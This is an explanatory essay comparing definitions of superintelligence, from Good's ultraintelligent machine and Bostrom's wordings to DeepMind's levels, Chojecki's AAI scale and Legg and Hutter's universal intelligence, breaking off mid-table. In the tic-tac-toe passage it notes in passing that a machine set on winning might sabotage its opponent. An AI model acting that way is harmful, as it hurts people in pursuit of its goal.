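# How superintelligence is defined: outperforming humans, answering any question, and reducing suffering

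## What do people mean by superintelligence?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far beyond that of humans. Most people who use the word mean a machine, usually one a step above artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. Philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and lawmakers don't all mean the same thing by the term. It can mean a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, comes close to knowing everything, or makes the world better.

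### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) gave the classic definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he described an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

Good wanted the definition for an argument. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is one, so it surpasses them at designing machines. Since people managed to design this machine, it should be able to design a better one. Its successor could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. People who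 quote the passage often omit that condition. History of Information's entry *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* stops just before it, while *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, prints it in full.

Good chose his threshold because crossing it would set off an intelligence explosion, but a lower threshold would be enough for that. A machine that was brilliant at designing machines would set off the explosion just as well, even if it couldn't write good poetry. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of later versions of the argument, likewise argues that only the domains that bear on improving intelligence matter to an intelligence explosion.

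The argument also assumes that a better machine is possible. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had considered that machines might reach a ceiling, where they would be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information but their other work would look uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed, and guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978.

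### Bostrom's two wordings

The definitions of superintelligence that people now quote come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The book *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines it more broadly, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

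These definitions differ in their point of comparison, because "the best human brains" has become "humans", which could mean an average adult. Thirty pages further into the book, the comparison is with the best human minds again, but over "many very general cognitive domains" instead of virtually all of them. Bostrom acknowledged the imprecision, calling one of these wordings tentative and another still quite vague. He needed a rough concept for a book about causes and consequences, but anyone who wants to apply it to an actual machine has to pick one definition.

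Neither definition mentions the system's goals, and both deliberately leave open what it is made of and whether it has conscious experience. A superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a dish of cultured brain tissue. Bostrom allowed that consciousness could matter greatly for some moral questions, but it was not his subject.

Bostrom's 1998 list includes wisdom, but he had removed it by 2014. He described wisdom as the ability to get the important things approximately right. He then imagined an organisation of superbly coordinated knowledge workers who could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but who neglected the risks to their own existence and collapsed. He wrote that such an organisation, if capable enough, would count as a superintelligence. Under the 1998 definition it arguably would not, because it lacked wisdom.

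Both versions require breadth. The chess program Deep Fritz could beat people at chess but do nothing else, so it was not a superintelligence. Bostrom was willing to speak of an "engineering superintelligence", provided the speaker states the restriction. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for software that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a protein-folding predictor. The same paper illustrates "virtually all" with a diagram of twenty domains, in which the superintelligence beats the human in seventeen. The diagram is only an illustration, but it is one of the few attempts to put a number on the phrase.

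### Faster, more numerous, or better

An intellect can exceed human ones in several ways. Bostrom's *FAQ* of August 1998 separates weak from strong superintelligence. Weak superintelligence is a human-like brain at a higher clock speed: at a thousand times the normal rate, it could think a thousand times as many thoughts in an hour. Strong superintelligence is also better in kind. However much one speeds up a dog's brain, it does not become the equivalent of a human one, and perhaps some minds stand to ours as ours stand to the dog's. (In the 2014 book "strong superintelligence" means something else, a level vastly above the combined abilities of all humanity.)

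The book replaces this pair with three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. In 1998 Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and perform badly in many fields. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In 2014 he allowed organisations to qualify, but set a very high standard. His example is MegaEarth, a hypothetical planet with our communication technology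 and a million times our population. If one person in every ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom used the early twenty-first century as the baseline because present-day humanity might already be close to qualifying by the standards of the Pleistocene.

A larger population may not produce proportionally more geniuses. In an online reading group on the book, a commenter on the post *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton, while today's far larger number of well-trained composers has not produced a thousand Mozarts. Others answered that earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries. Either way, population is a poor measure of collective intelligence, and whether MegaEarth counts as a superintelligence would depend on what its inhabitants achieved.

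Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". This is the hardest form to define, because nobody has encountered a mind smarter than the smartest humans. Bostrom described it by analogy, as exceeding human intelligence by roughly as much as ours exceeds that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He also pointed to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal. All humans may lack other talents in the same way.

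Bostrom treated the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) as equivalent for practical purposes, because any of them could in time build the others. But they differ in what they can do directly. Speed helps with long series of steps that must be done in order, and a collective helps with work that can be split into parts. Some problems may be solvable only by a quality superintelligence.

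### Why "optimal" has to count

All these definitions speak of exceeding humans, and in some tasks there is no room to exceed them. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the right aims), deals with this by grading performance one domain at a time:

| Level | Performance in the domain |
|---|---|
| Subhuman | Worse than most humans |
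| Par-human | About as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others |
| Weakly superhuman | Better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time |
| Strongly superhuman | Better than all humans by a significant margin |
| Optimal | Impossible to do better |

A superintelligence, on this account, is either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. The "or" is there for games like tic-tac-toe. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, so no machine can beat a competent child at it, however clever the machine is. Read literally, Good's requirement to far surpass people at *all* intellectual activities would let one children's game disqualify every possible machine. Bostrom's "virtually all" avoids the trouble by leaving some slack. Arbital's version avoids it by counting perfect play as a pass. (In a real room, the entry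 adds, a machine that badly wanted to win might sabotage the other player, and there its advantage would return.)

The Arbital entry also states that a superintelligence would not know everything. It might be unable to give the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, for example. But a human should not be able to predict the direction of its error. If someone argued that it would guess ten per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light, the superintelligence would already have accounted for that.

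A similar condition applies to action. Let U measure how well the machine's goal is achieved, and let E[U | π] be the expected value of U under a course of action π. If a person predicts that a superintelligence will choose π₀, and someone can think of an alternative π₁ with E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀], then the prediction is probably wrong, since the machine would have found π₁ too. A machine is therefore not superintelligent if, in some case, a human can reliably find an action that serves the machine's goal better than the one it chooses. Applying this test requires knowing the machine's goal.

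### From a definition to a test

An operational definition gives observers a procedure for deciding whether a system meets it. Alan Turing's definition of "thinking" is the famous precedent. According to Good, Turing avoided metaphysics by defining it as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter in a way that resembles a human being. People can run this test even if they disagree about whether it captures what thinking is.

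To compare a system with humans, evaluators must specify four things. The first is which humans to use for comparison, such as a median adult, the best expert in each field, or a large organised team. The second is the set of tasks, and the third is the margin by which the system must win. The fourth is the test procedure, including who sets the tasks, who marks them and what counts as a result.

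The usual definitions supply the first three parts loosely and omit the fourth. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper on whether an AI's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, is an exception. It defines a superhuman AI as one that would exceed the best human in all or almost all tasks. Where no clear scale exists, as with works of art, most of the human population should agree that the AI's work is among the very best. This at least provides a procedure, though one that would take a lot of effort to carry out. It is also a weaker standard, which the paper doesn't acknowledge, because work can be among the very best without exceeding the best human work.

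| Definition | Reference group | Task set | Margin | Test procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any human, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" | None |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | None |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" | None |
| Arbital | All humans | All cognitive domains | Significant, or optimal play | None stated |
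| *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* | The best human | All or almost all tasks | Any | Majority opinion where no scale exists |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the question of which tasks and types of intelligence "super" refers to, and which humans a superintelligence is compared with, but treats a detailed discussion as beyond its scope.

### Three families, and "godlike AI"

Every definition so far is relative to humans. Definitions in a second family are absolute, meaning they measure a machine against a fixed standard. That standard may be mathematical, like the "universal intelligence" explained in a later section, or an ideal, such as answering every question correctly. A third family judges a machine by its effect on the welfare of beings whose lives can go well or badly.

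Good's early writing has elements of all three definitions. In his 1962 essay, he called the coming machines "futuristic oracles" and hoped for an effective *deus ex machina*. But he did not define the machines as beneficial. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) expected the explosion to end in either Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He said that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which would be unnecessary if they had that aim by definition.

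Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, brought the label "God-like AI" to a wide public in April 2023 with a *Financial Times* essay, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-like AI*. Hogarth (2023) proposed the label because he thought the three letters of "AGI" understated what they stood for. He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. This definition doesn't mention omniscience, although the label sounds like one of the absolute definitions. Earlier in the essay, he described AGI by comparison with humans, as usually meaning a system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can.

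Readers disputed the term at once. One called it sensationalist and an easy target for critics in a comment on a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong. Another defended it there as shorthand for powers traditionally ascribed to gods. The label is a problem because it invites a different standard from the one Hogarth set, and a proof that no machine can know everything would not refute his warning.

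### Why the wording matters

Loose wording causes the most visible confusion when people predict dates. In surveys that Bostrom reported in 2014, experts estimated when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Their combined median answer was a 50% chance by 2040. They also estimated how long superintelligence would take after that, and their combined answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The experts therefore thought the two thresholds might be decades apart, so two people who agree about how technology will develop can still give very different years for "when AI overtakes us" if they mean different thresholds.

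*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) takes the word "general" literally. It argues that humans are not fully general, so a truly general machine would outperform them, which makes AGI and superintelligence the same thing. The paper adds that AI is already smarter than any human if performance is averaged over all possible problems. This claim follows from a definition of intelligence rather than a forecast, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 can still accept it.

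Misunderstandings about the term matter more when someone proposes a ban. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for preventing the development of both AGI and superintelligence, and calls "human-level AI" too vague because it doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. It defines AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above top human level, and describes superintelligent systems as ones that could supplant companies, nations or civilisation as a whole. A machine that beat every individual expert in practically every field, but could not yet replace a large company, would be a superintelligence under Bostrom's 1998 definition but would not fit that description. Someone who wants to prohibit superintelligence and someone who wants to build it might both be content with that machine, or both be alarmed by it, but they couldn't tell which from the word "superintelligence"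 alone.

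## Better than which humans, at which tasks, and by how much?

Three recent proposals, two of them from Google DeepMind, are more specific than Good's or Bostrom's definitions about what a superintelligence has to outperform, and they set very different thresholds.

### Five levels, with superintelligence at the top

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard, and is classed as either narrow or general.

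| Level | Performance | A narrow system at this level | Name for a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | Emerging AGI |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Competent AGI |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | Expert AGI |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Virtuoso AGI |
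| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures) | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 "Exceptional" in September 2025. A Level 0 covers software that contains no AI.

From Level 2 upward, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill. For example, evaluators would compare a system's English writing only with that of people literate and fluent in English. The last step, from 99% to 100%, is larger than it looks, because if a million people have a skill, ten thousand of them still outperform a system at the 99th percentile.

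Outperforming 100% of humans is also hard to measure, because evaluators have to find the best person at the task. Testing a few thousand people is enough to estimate the 99th percentile, but a random sample of a thousand from a million people has only one chance in a thousand of including the best one. Chess has rankings and tournaments that identify the best players, but nobody knows who the world's best divorce lawyer is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, also finds that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification.

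"Outperforms all humans" can mean outperforming each person overall or outperforming the best person at individual tasks. A system that equaled the best expert in every field but beat none of them would outperform everyone overall, because no living person has that range. It would still fall short of Level 5, because it wouldn't outperform the best human at any single task. *From AGI to ASI* describes a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks as arguably a form of superintelligence, and places it between its definitions of AGI and ASI.

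Level 5 has no minimum margin, so a system that slightly outperformed the best human at most tasks would qualify. It would not meet Bostrom's 2014 definition, which requires a system to "greatly exceed" humans.

Morris and colleagues required a system to reach the standard on "most" cognitive tasks, but left open which tasks these are, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning new skills, are compulsory. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people fail at many things and are still generally intelligent. They didn't propose a benchmark, but wanted testers to keep adding new tasks, because nobody can list everything that a general system might do. It is easier to show that a system does *not* reach a level, because testers only need several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately.

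A system that beats everyone at a third of all tasks is neither narrow nor general in the ordinary sense. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the two-valued scale of "narrow" and "general" for this reason. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), offers graded levels of generality instead.

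Morris and colleagues also gave credit for skills that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. A machine that can do these things outperforms all humans at them by definition. But including such tasks can inflate the share of tasks on which a system beats humans. Suppose a system beats the best human on 90 of 100 tasks. If testers add 100 more tasks that it can do and no human can, its share rises from 90% to 95%, although it has become no better at the ten tasks where it loses.

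### Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and has since revised, sets a much higher bar. An ASI must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural artefacts (such as textbooks) available in 2010. It must also be about ten or more times as fast as they are, and do all this in virtually all domains of human activity.

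Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 person-years, or 5,000 forty-year careers. The machine would have to beat the result of that work within about a year. *From AGI to ASI* compares the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

A larger group isn't always better, since twenty thousand people would probably write a worse sonnet than one good poet. The paper therefore defines the group's performance as the best that one person or a well-coordinated group of the ideal size, recruited from the whole population, could achieve. It uses groups because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. With a standard this high, it doesn't matter much whether such a system counts as one mind or many.

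The paper fixes the date because human performance improves with better tools and education. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI on any task by building one and letting it do the task. According to the paper, the experts could not do this in ten years with 2010 technology.

The problem arises well before that extreme. Suppose the human team may use any tool on the market, including the AI system it is competing against. The team can then submit the system's answers as its own, so the system can never beat the team. If a definition lets people use every current tool, no widely available machine can be superintelligent under it. With 2010 technology, the experts would have computers and search engines, but not the AI systems that followed AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current boom in deep learning in 2012.

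Someone who wants "superintelligence" to mean the same thing in 2026 and 2040 needs a fixed baseline, but a fixed baseline is wrong for some other purposes. Morris and colleagues discussed whether the humans in a comparison should have tools, and gave the example of self-driving cars. Comparing such a car with a driver who has no modern safety technology is not very informative for deciding whether the car is safe enough, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has some. A regulator therefore needs a baseline that changes as technology does.

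Nobody could run DeepMind's comparison as described, because today's experts cannot forget what they have learned since 2010. Evaluators could instead take what a research field achieved between 2000 and 2010, and ask a machine that knew only what people knew in 2000 to do better in one year. But current models learned from texts that contain the answers, so developers would have to train a new one on texts from 2000 or earlier. Evaluators could also give a machine an open problem that a large field has failed to solve for decades. A machine that solved it in a year would have outperformed the field on that problem, but this would be little evidence that it could outperform people in virtually all domains.

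The speed condition also needs an exception. A drug trial that follows patients for ten years cannot finish in one year, however intelligent the machine that designed it. Either such tasks are among the exceptions that "virtually all" allows, or the tenfold speed applies only to the thinking.

### When humans have nothing to add

*From AGI to ASI* also considers a definition it calls "human obsolescence", under which an ASI is a system that performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans.

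This turns the problem of the moving target into a test. Let *s* be the system's score alone, *h* the humans' score alone and *t* their score as a team. The team can always submit the better of the two answers, provided that people can tell which is better, so *t* is at least as high as both *s* and *h*. The system passes if *t* is no higher than *s*, which means *h* is no higher than *s*. A system that passes is at least as good as the humans, whatever tools they have, so the definition needs no fixed date. It also works for games like tic-tac-toe, where nobody can improve on a machine that already plays perfectly.

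A system can beat all humans and still fail this test. For example, a chess program might defeat every grandmaster yet play slightly better when one checks its moves. The paper therefore considers this bar higher than its main definition, potentially quite a bit higher, because people who use AI to extend their own abilities might keep contributing even to much more powerful systems.

The paper nevertheless keeps its main definition. It argues that the term "human obsolescence" could mislead, because even if humans could add no cognitive work to a system's own, people would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. This objection is more to the name than to the test. The test would be hard to apply in practice because evaluators would have to show that humans add *nothing*. If one group of people fails to improve on the system's work, another group might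 succeed, or the same group might after learning to work with the system better.

### A lead measured in standard errors

Of the three proposals, only the third, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025), has a formula for the margin. Its scale is based on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can use. The "AAI" levels run from AAI-0 for fixed scripts, through AAI-4 for full AGI, to AAI-5 for superintelligence.

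Testers sort tasks into families, and the AI agent and a group of human experts do the same tasks under the same constraints. Each task gets a score between 0 and 1. The agent's margin in a family is

m = (mean score of agent − mean score of experts) / standard error

and the standard error is s/√n, where n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the agent and the experts. The agent needs a margin of at least ζ in every family. Chojecki suggested ζ = 2, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence that the difference isn't due to chance.

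The formula measures how *certain* the lead is, and a certain lead can be tiny. Suppose the agent's mean score is 0.01 higher than the experts', and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Tasks in the family | Standard error | m | Result with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.5 | Fails |
| 400 | 0.005 | 2 | Just passes |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | Passes easily |

The agent is equally good in all three rows. Testers can turn a lead of one percentage point into a "superhuman margin" by adding more tasks of the same kind. An agent with a lead twenty times as large can still fail. If its lead is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a family of five tasks, its margin is only about 1.5.

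A significance test is still useful for ruling out luck, but the definition needs a separate minimum for the size of the lead. One option is to divide the lead by s alone, without √n. This gives 0.1 in every row of the table, so adding tasks no longer raises the result. But if scores stop at 1 and the experts already average 0.95, no agent can lead by more than 0.05, however capable it is. DeepMind's definition avoids this by expressing the margin in people and years, which have no upper limit. The AI Futures Project's definition uses the gap between ordinary professionals and the best humans as its unit.

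Chojecki also allowed the best automated systems to replace human experts as the opponent. In chess, the agent would then have to beat the strongest engine, which is much harder than beating any person.

AAI-5 has five further conditions:

- The agent's rate of self-improvement, per unit of resources it spends, must be steady or rising in at least 80% of the task families, and must not fall by more than a set amount in the others.
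- It must score at least 0.9 for coordination, for the accuracy of its probability estimates and, if it controls a robot, for physical action.
- It must score at least 0.9 for cost-effectiveness, which depends on how many tasks it completes per hour for each dollar of hourly cost.
- It must score at least 0.8 for innovation, which combines how often it adopts useful new tools and how often it successfully revises itself.
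- Its overall score must be two fixed steps above its score at AAI-4. If each step doubles the odds, for example, a system that had 0.9 at AAI-4 (odds of 9 to 1) needs odds of 36 to 1, or about 0.973.

Under Chojecki's definition, a machine could beat every expert at everything and still not be superintelligent, if it had stopped improving or cost too much to run. I. J. Good had to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would be able to design a better one, whereas Chojecki makes self-improvement part of the definition. That leaves open whether a machine that outperforms everyone would also meet the other conditions.

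Chojecki also proved that an AAI-3 system, or "baby AGI", reaches AAI-5 after spending a finite amount of resources, but this result follows largely from its assumptions. These include that every ability below its required level keeps rising at some minimum rate until it reaches that level, and that every margin below ζ does the same. A system that satisfies these assumptions will eventually meet the ability and margin requirements, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that any real system satisfies them.

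### Combining a hundred scores

AI systems tend to perform far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. Whether such a system counts as superintelligent depends on how evaluators combine its results across tasks.

A system might perform three times as well as the best human on 90 of 100 tasks and one-fifth as well on the other 10.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.72 |
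| Geometric mean | 2.29 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.25 |
| Minimum | 0.2 |
| Coverage (share of tasks on which it beats the best human) | 90% |

The arithmetic mean is (90 × 3 + 10 × 0.2) / 100 = 2.72. The ten weak tasks hardly affect it. If the system couldn't do them at all, the mean would fall only to 2.70.

The harmonic mean is the right average if the numbers are speeds and somebody needs all hundred tasks done. Suppose the best human takes an hour for each task, while the system takes 30 hours for the 90 tasks it is good at and 50 hours for the other ten. The human finishes in 100 hours and the system in 80, so the system is only 25% faster overall, even though it is three times as fast at 90 of the tasks.

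Chojecki used a weighted geometric mean to combine ten broad abilities into one score, to penalise lopsided systems. A zero on any ability makes the whole score zero. But in our example the geometric mean is still well above 2, so a system is penalised much less for being weak at something than for being unable to do it at all.

The strictest rule is a minimum rule, which scores a system by its worst result. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) applies one to the test sets within each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory. One reason to be this strict is that strengths can hide weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which compares AI with a well-educated adult, describes "capability contortions", in which a system uses its strengths to work around a serious deficit and so looks more general than it is.

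Here is how the example fares under the definitions so far:

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Fails | It must far surpass humans at *all* intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 and 2014 | Probably passes | 90% may count as "practically every" or "virtually all", and three times as good as "much" better |
| Arbital | Fails | It is neither strongly superhuman nor optimal at ten tasks |
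| Level 5 | Unclear | It beats all humans at most tasks, but the other ten may disqualify it |
| DeepMind's ASI | Probably fails | Three times one person is a small lead compared with thousands of experts, and it loses to one person at ten tasks |
| AAI-5, margin only | Depends | The result changes with how testers group the tasks |

The verdict under Bostrom's definition depends on the diagram mentioned earlier, in which outperforming humans in 85% of the domains is enough. If "virtually all" is read as 99%, the system would not qualify.

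Morris and colleagues gave two rules that can conflict over whether a system reaches Level 5. The first requires the system to beat everyone at a large enough share of tasks. They mentioned 90% as a possible threshold but declined to adopt a number. The second denies a system a level if it can't adequately do several tasks that people typically can. Suppose a system beats everyone at 90 of 100 tasks but reaches only a fifth of the best human's performance on the other ten. It would pass the first rule if the threshold were 90%. Depending on the task, a fifth of the best human's performance might be better than an ordinary person's or much worse. If it is much worse on most of the ten, the second rule would disqualify the system.

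For AAI-5, suppose there are ten families of ten tasks each. If the ten weak tasks all belong to one family, the system loses to the experts there and fails. If each family instead contains one weak task and nine strong ones, the same system has a mean of 2.72 in every family. The margin formula gives m ≈ 6.1 for these ratios, three times the suggested threshold.

Coverage has the same weakness. If testers split each of the ten weak tasks into ten smaller ones, the system wins 90 of 190 tasks, and its coverage drops from 90% to 47%. A definition based on "most tasks" or "virtually all domains" is therefore incomplete without an agreed list of tasks, and evaluators should settle the list before seeing any results.

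### Are humans a poor yardstick?

Some researchers reject the comparison with humans altogether. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. It also argues that humans don't satisfy any formal notion of generality, because they are good at the narrow range of tasks they have adapted to.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, develop this second point in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people define generality in human terms and then conclude that humans are general. Evolution made us good at what our survival depended on, such as walking and seeing, and we don't notice what we can't do. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Writing a program that plays far better than Carlsen isn't particularly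 difficult today, so they say he is good at chess for a human but not by any objective standard.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans always have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

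This seems right about humans, but it is a weaker objection to definitions of superintelligence than to definitions of AGI. Whether humans are general matters if AGI means "general, like a human", but a definition of superintelligence only needs humans as a threshold to exceed. Engineers similarly rated steam engines in horsepower without treating horses as the ideal of mechanical power.

However, how hard it is to beat the best human by a factor of three depends on how close that person already is to the best possible performance. Chess turned out to leave a lot of room to improve on Carlsen, tic-tac-toe leaves none, and for most tasks nobody knows how much room there is. "Three times the best human" can therefore be a small achievement in one field and impossible in another, and an average over fields mixes the two.

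Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. It doesn't need these skills in advance. They would measure progress by how fast it learns new skills, which they argue frees evaluators from testing an endless list of skills one by one.

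SAI shares the difficulties of the other definitions. It still compares the machine with humans, and "any task" is a stricter requirement than "most tasks". The definition doesn't specify what makes a task useful. It also sets no minimum speed, so a system that needed a century to learn each task would seem to qualify. Since a system will learn some things faster than others, evaluators would still need to choose tasks and combine the results.

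They also argue that specialists will beat generalists, because a system that spends resources on folding laundry has less left for predicting how proteins fold. But they acknowledge that a general system could match the specialist if it contained specialised parts. If a program passed each task to the right one of a hundred specialists, a definition based on performance would treat the whole as a single general system. Their argument is therefore about how to build a superintelligence and doesn't change how well a system must perform to count as one.

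### Is it intelligence or just better equipment?

Another objection is that machines may outperform people by a wide margin without being more *intelligent*. When researchers explain why machines will pull ahead, they usually point to speed, memory and the ability to make copies. *From AGI to ASI*, for example, lists faster input and output, faster processing, larger working memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and direct sharing of experience. According to the objection, these are all better equipment for the same kind of thinking, and nobody calls a calculator a superior intellect because it multiplies faster. On this view, a real superintelligence would have to do something that people couldn't do even with unlimited time.

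For most of the definitions in this section, the objection makes no difference. Morris and colleagues define AGI, as a matter of principle, by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Bostrom counts a system that is "just like us but much faster" because speed superintelligence is one of his three forms. If a machine does ten years of a research field's work in one year, the consequences for the field are the same whatever we call the cause.

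The proposed test also excludes too much. A computer program is a list of simple steps, and a person with enough paper and unlimited time could carry them out by hand. No program could therefore do something that a person with unlimited time couldn't, so no computer could pass the test, even one that far surpassed all of human science.

The same issue divides Hassabis from Goldfeder and his colleagues. If we ignore limits on time and memory, humans can in principle solve anything a computer can, and machines can only be better equipped, not more intelligent. If we count those limits as part of what makes one mind more capable than another, a machine with fewer of them can be more intelligent. It is inconsistent to cite the limits as evidence that humans are narrow but ignore them when arguing that machines are only better equipped.

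A more modest version of the objection says that evidence of faster and larger systems isn't evidence of Bostrom's *quality* superintelligence, a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a chimpanzee's. That seems correct, and it could matter for safety. If the danger comes from familiar mistakes made very fast and at large scale, people can study those mistakes in existing systems and prepare for them. It is much less clear how to prepare for thoughts that no human could follow. Some who make the objection doubt that such thoughts are possible, because an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time. But that again assumes unlimited time. A human can't follow an explanation that takes two hundred years to read, even if every step is simple.

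If, as the objection holds, better equipment doesn't count for the machine, it shouldn't count for the humans either, and the experts would have to work without computers, libraries or even notebooks. Few people would find that comparison interesting, so to make a fair one, evaluators have to decide how much equipment each side gets. Chojecki put the agent and the experts under the same price caps and other constraints. *From AGI to ASI* limits the humans to the technology of 2010 and sets no limit for the machine, so a system could meet its definition by using a thousand times as much computing power as the humans.

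## Can intelligence be measured without comparing machines to humans?

IQ scores are relative. A score of 130 measures how far a person is above the average of some group, but not how much that person can do. This is a problem for machines, because one program may outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and new technology keeps changing the comparison group. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) therefore proposes an absolute measure that doesn't refer to humans.

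### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. In each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter used rewards because a general test can't assume that the agent understands instructions, which is also why people train dogs with treats.

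In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, a good player will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job can be described in terms of actions, observations and rewards.

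An environment never gives more than 1 in total reward, so the agent's expected total reward in an environment is a score between 0 and 1.

### A weight for every environment

A single score has to combine the marks from many environments. Legg and Hutter included every *computable* environment, meaning any that a computer program could simulate, with or without random events. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight, and simpler ones get more.

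The reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for k = 5. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of observations, so an agent needs some way to choose among them. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that, on average, choose the simple rule.

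Legg and Hutter measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. The complexity K(μ) of an environment μ is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

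Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

A toy version with only three environments shows how this works:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
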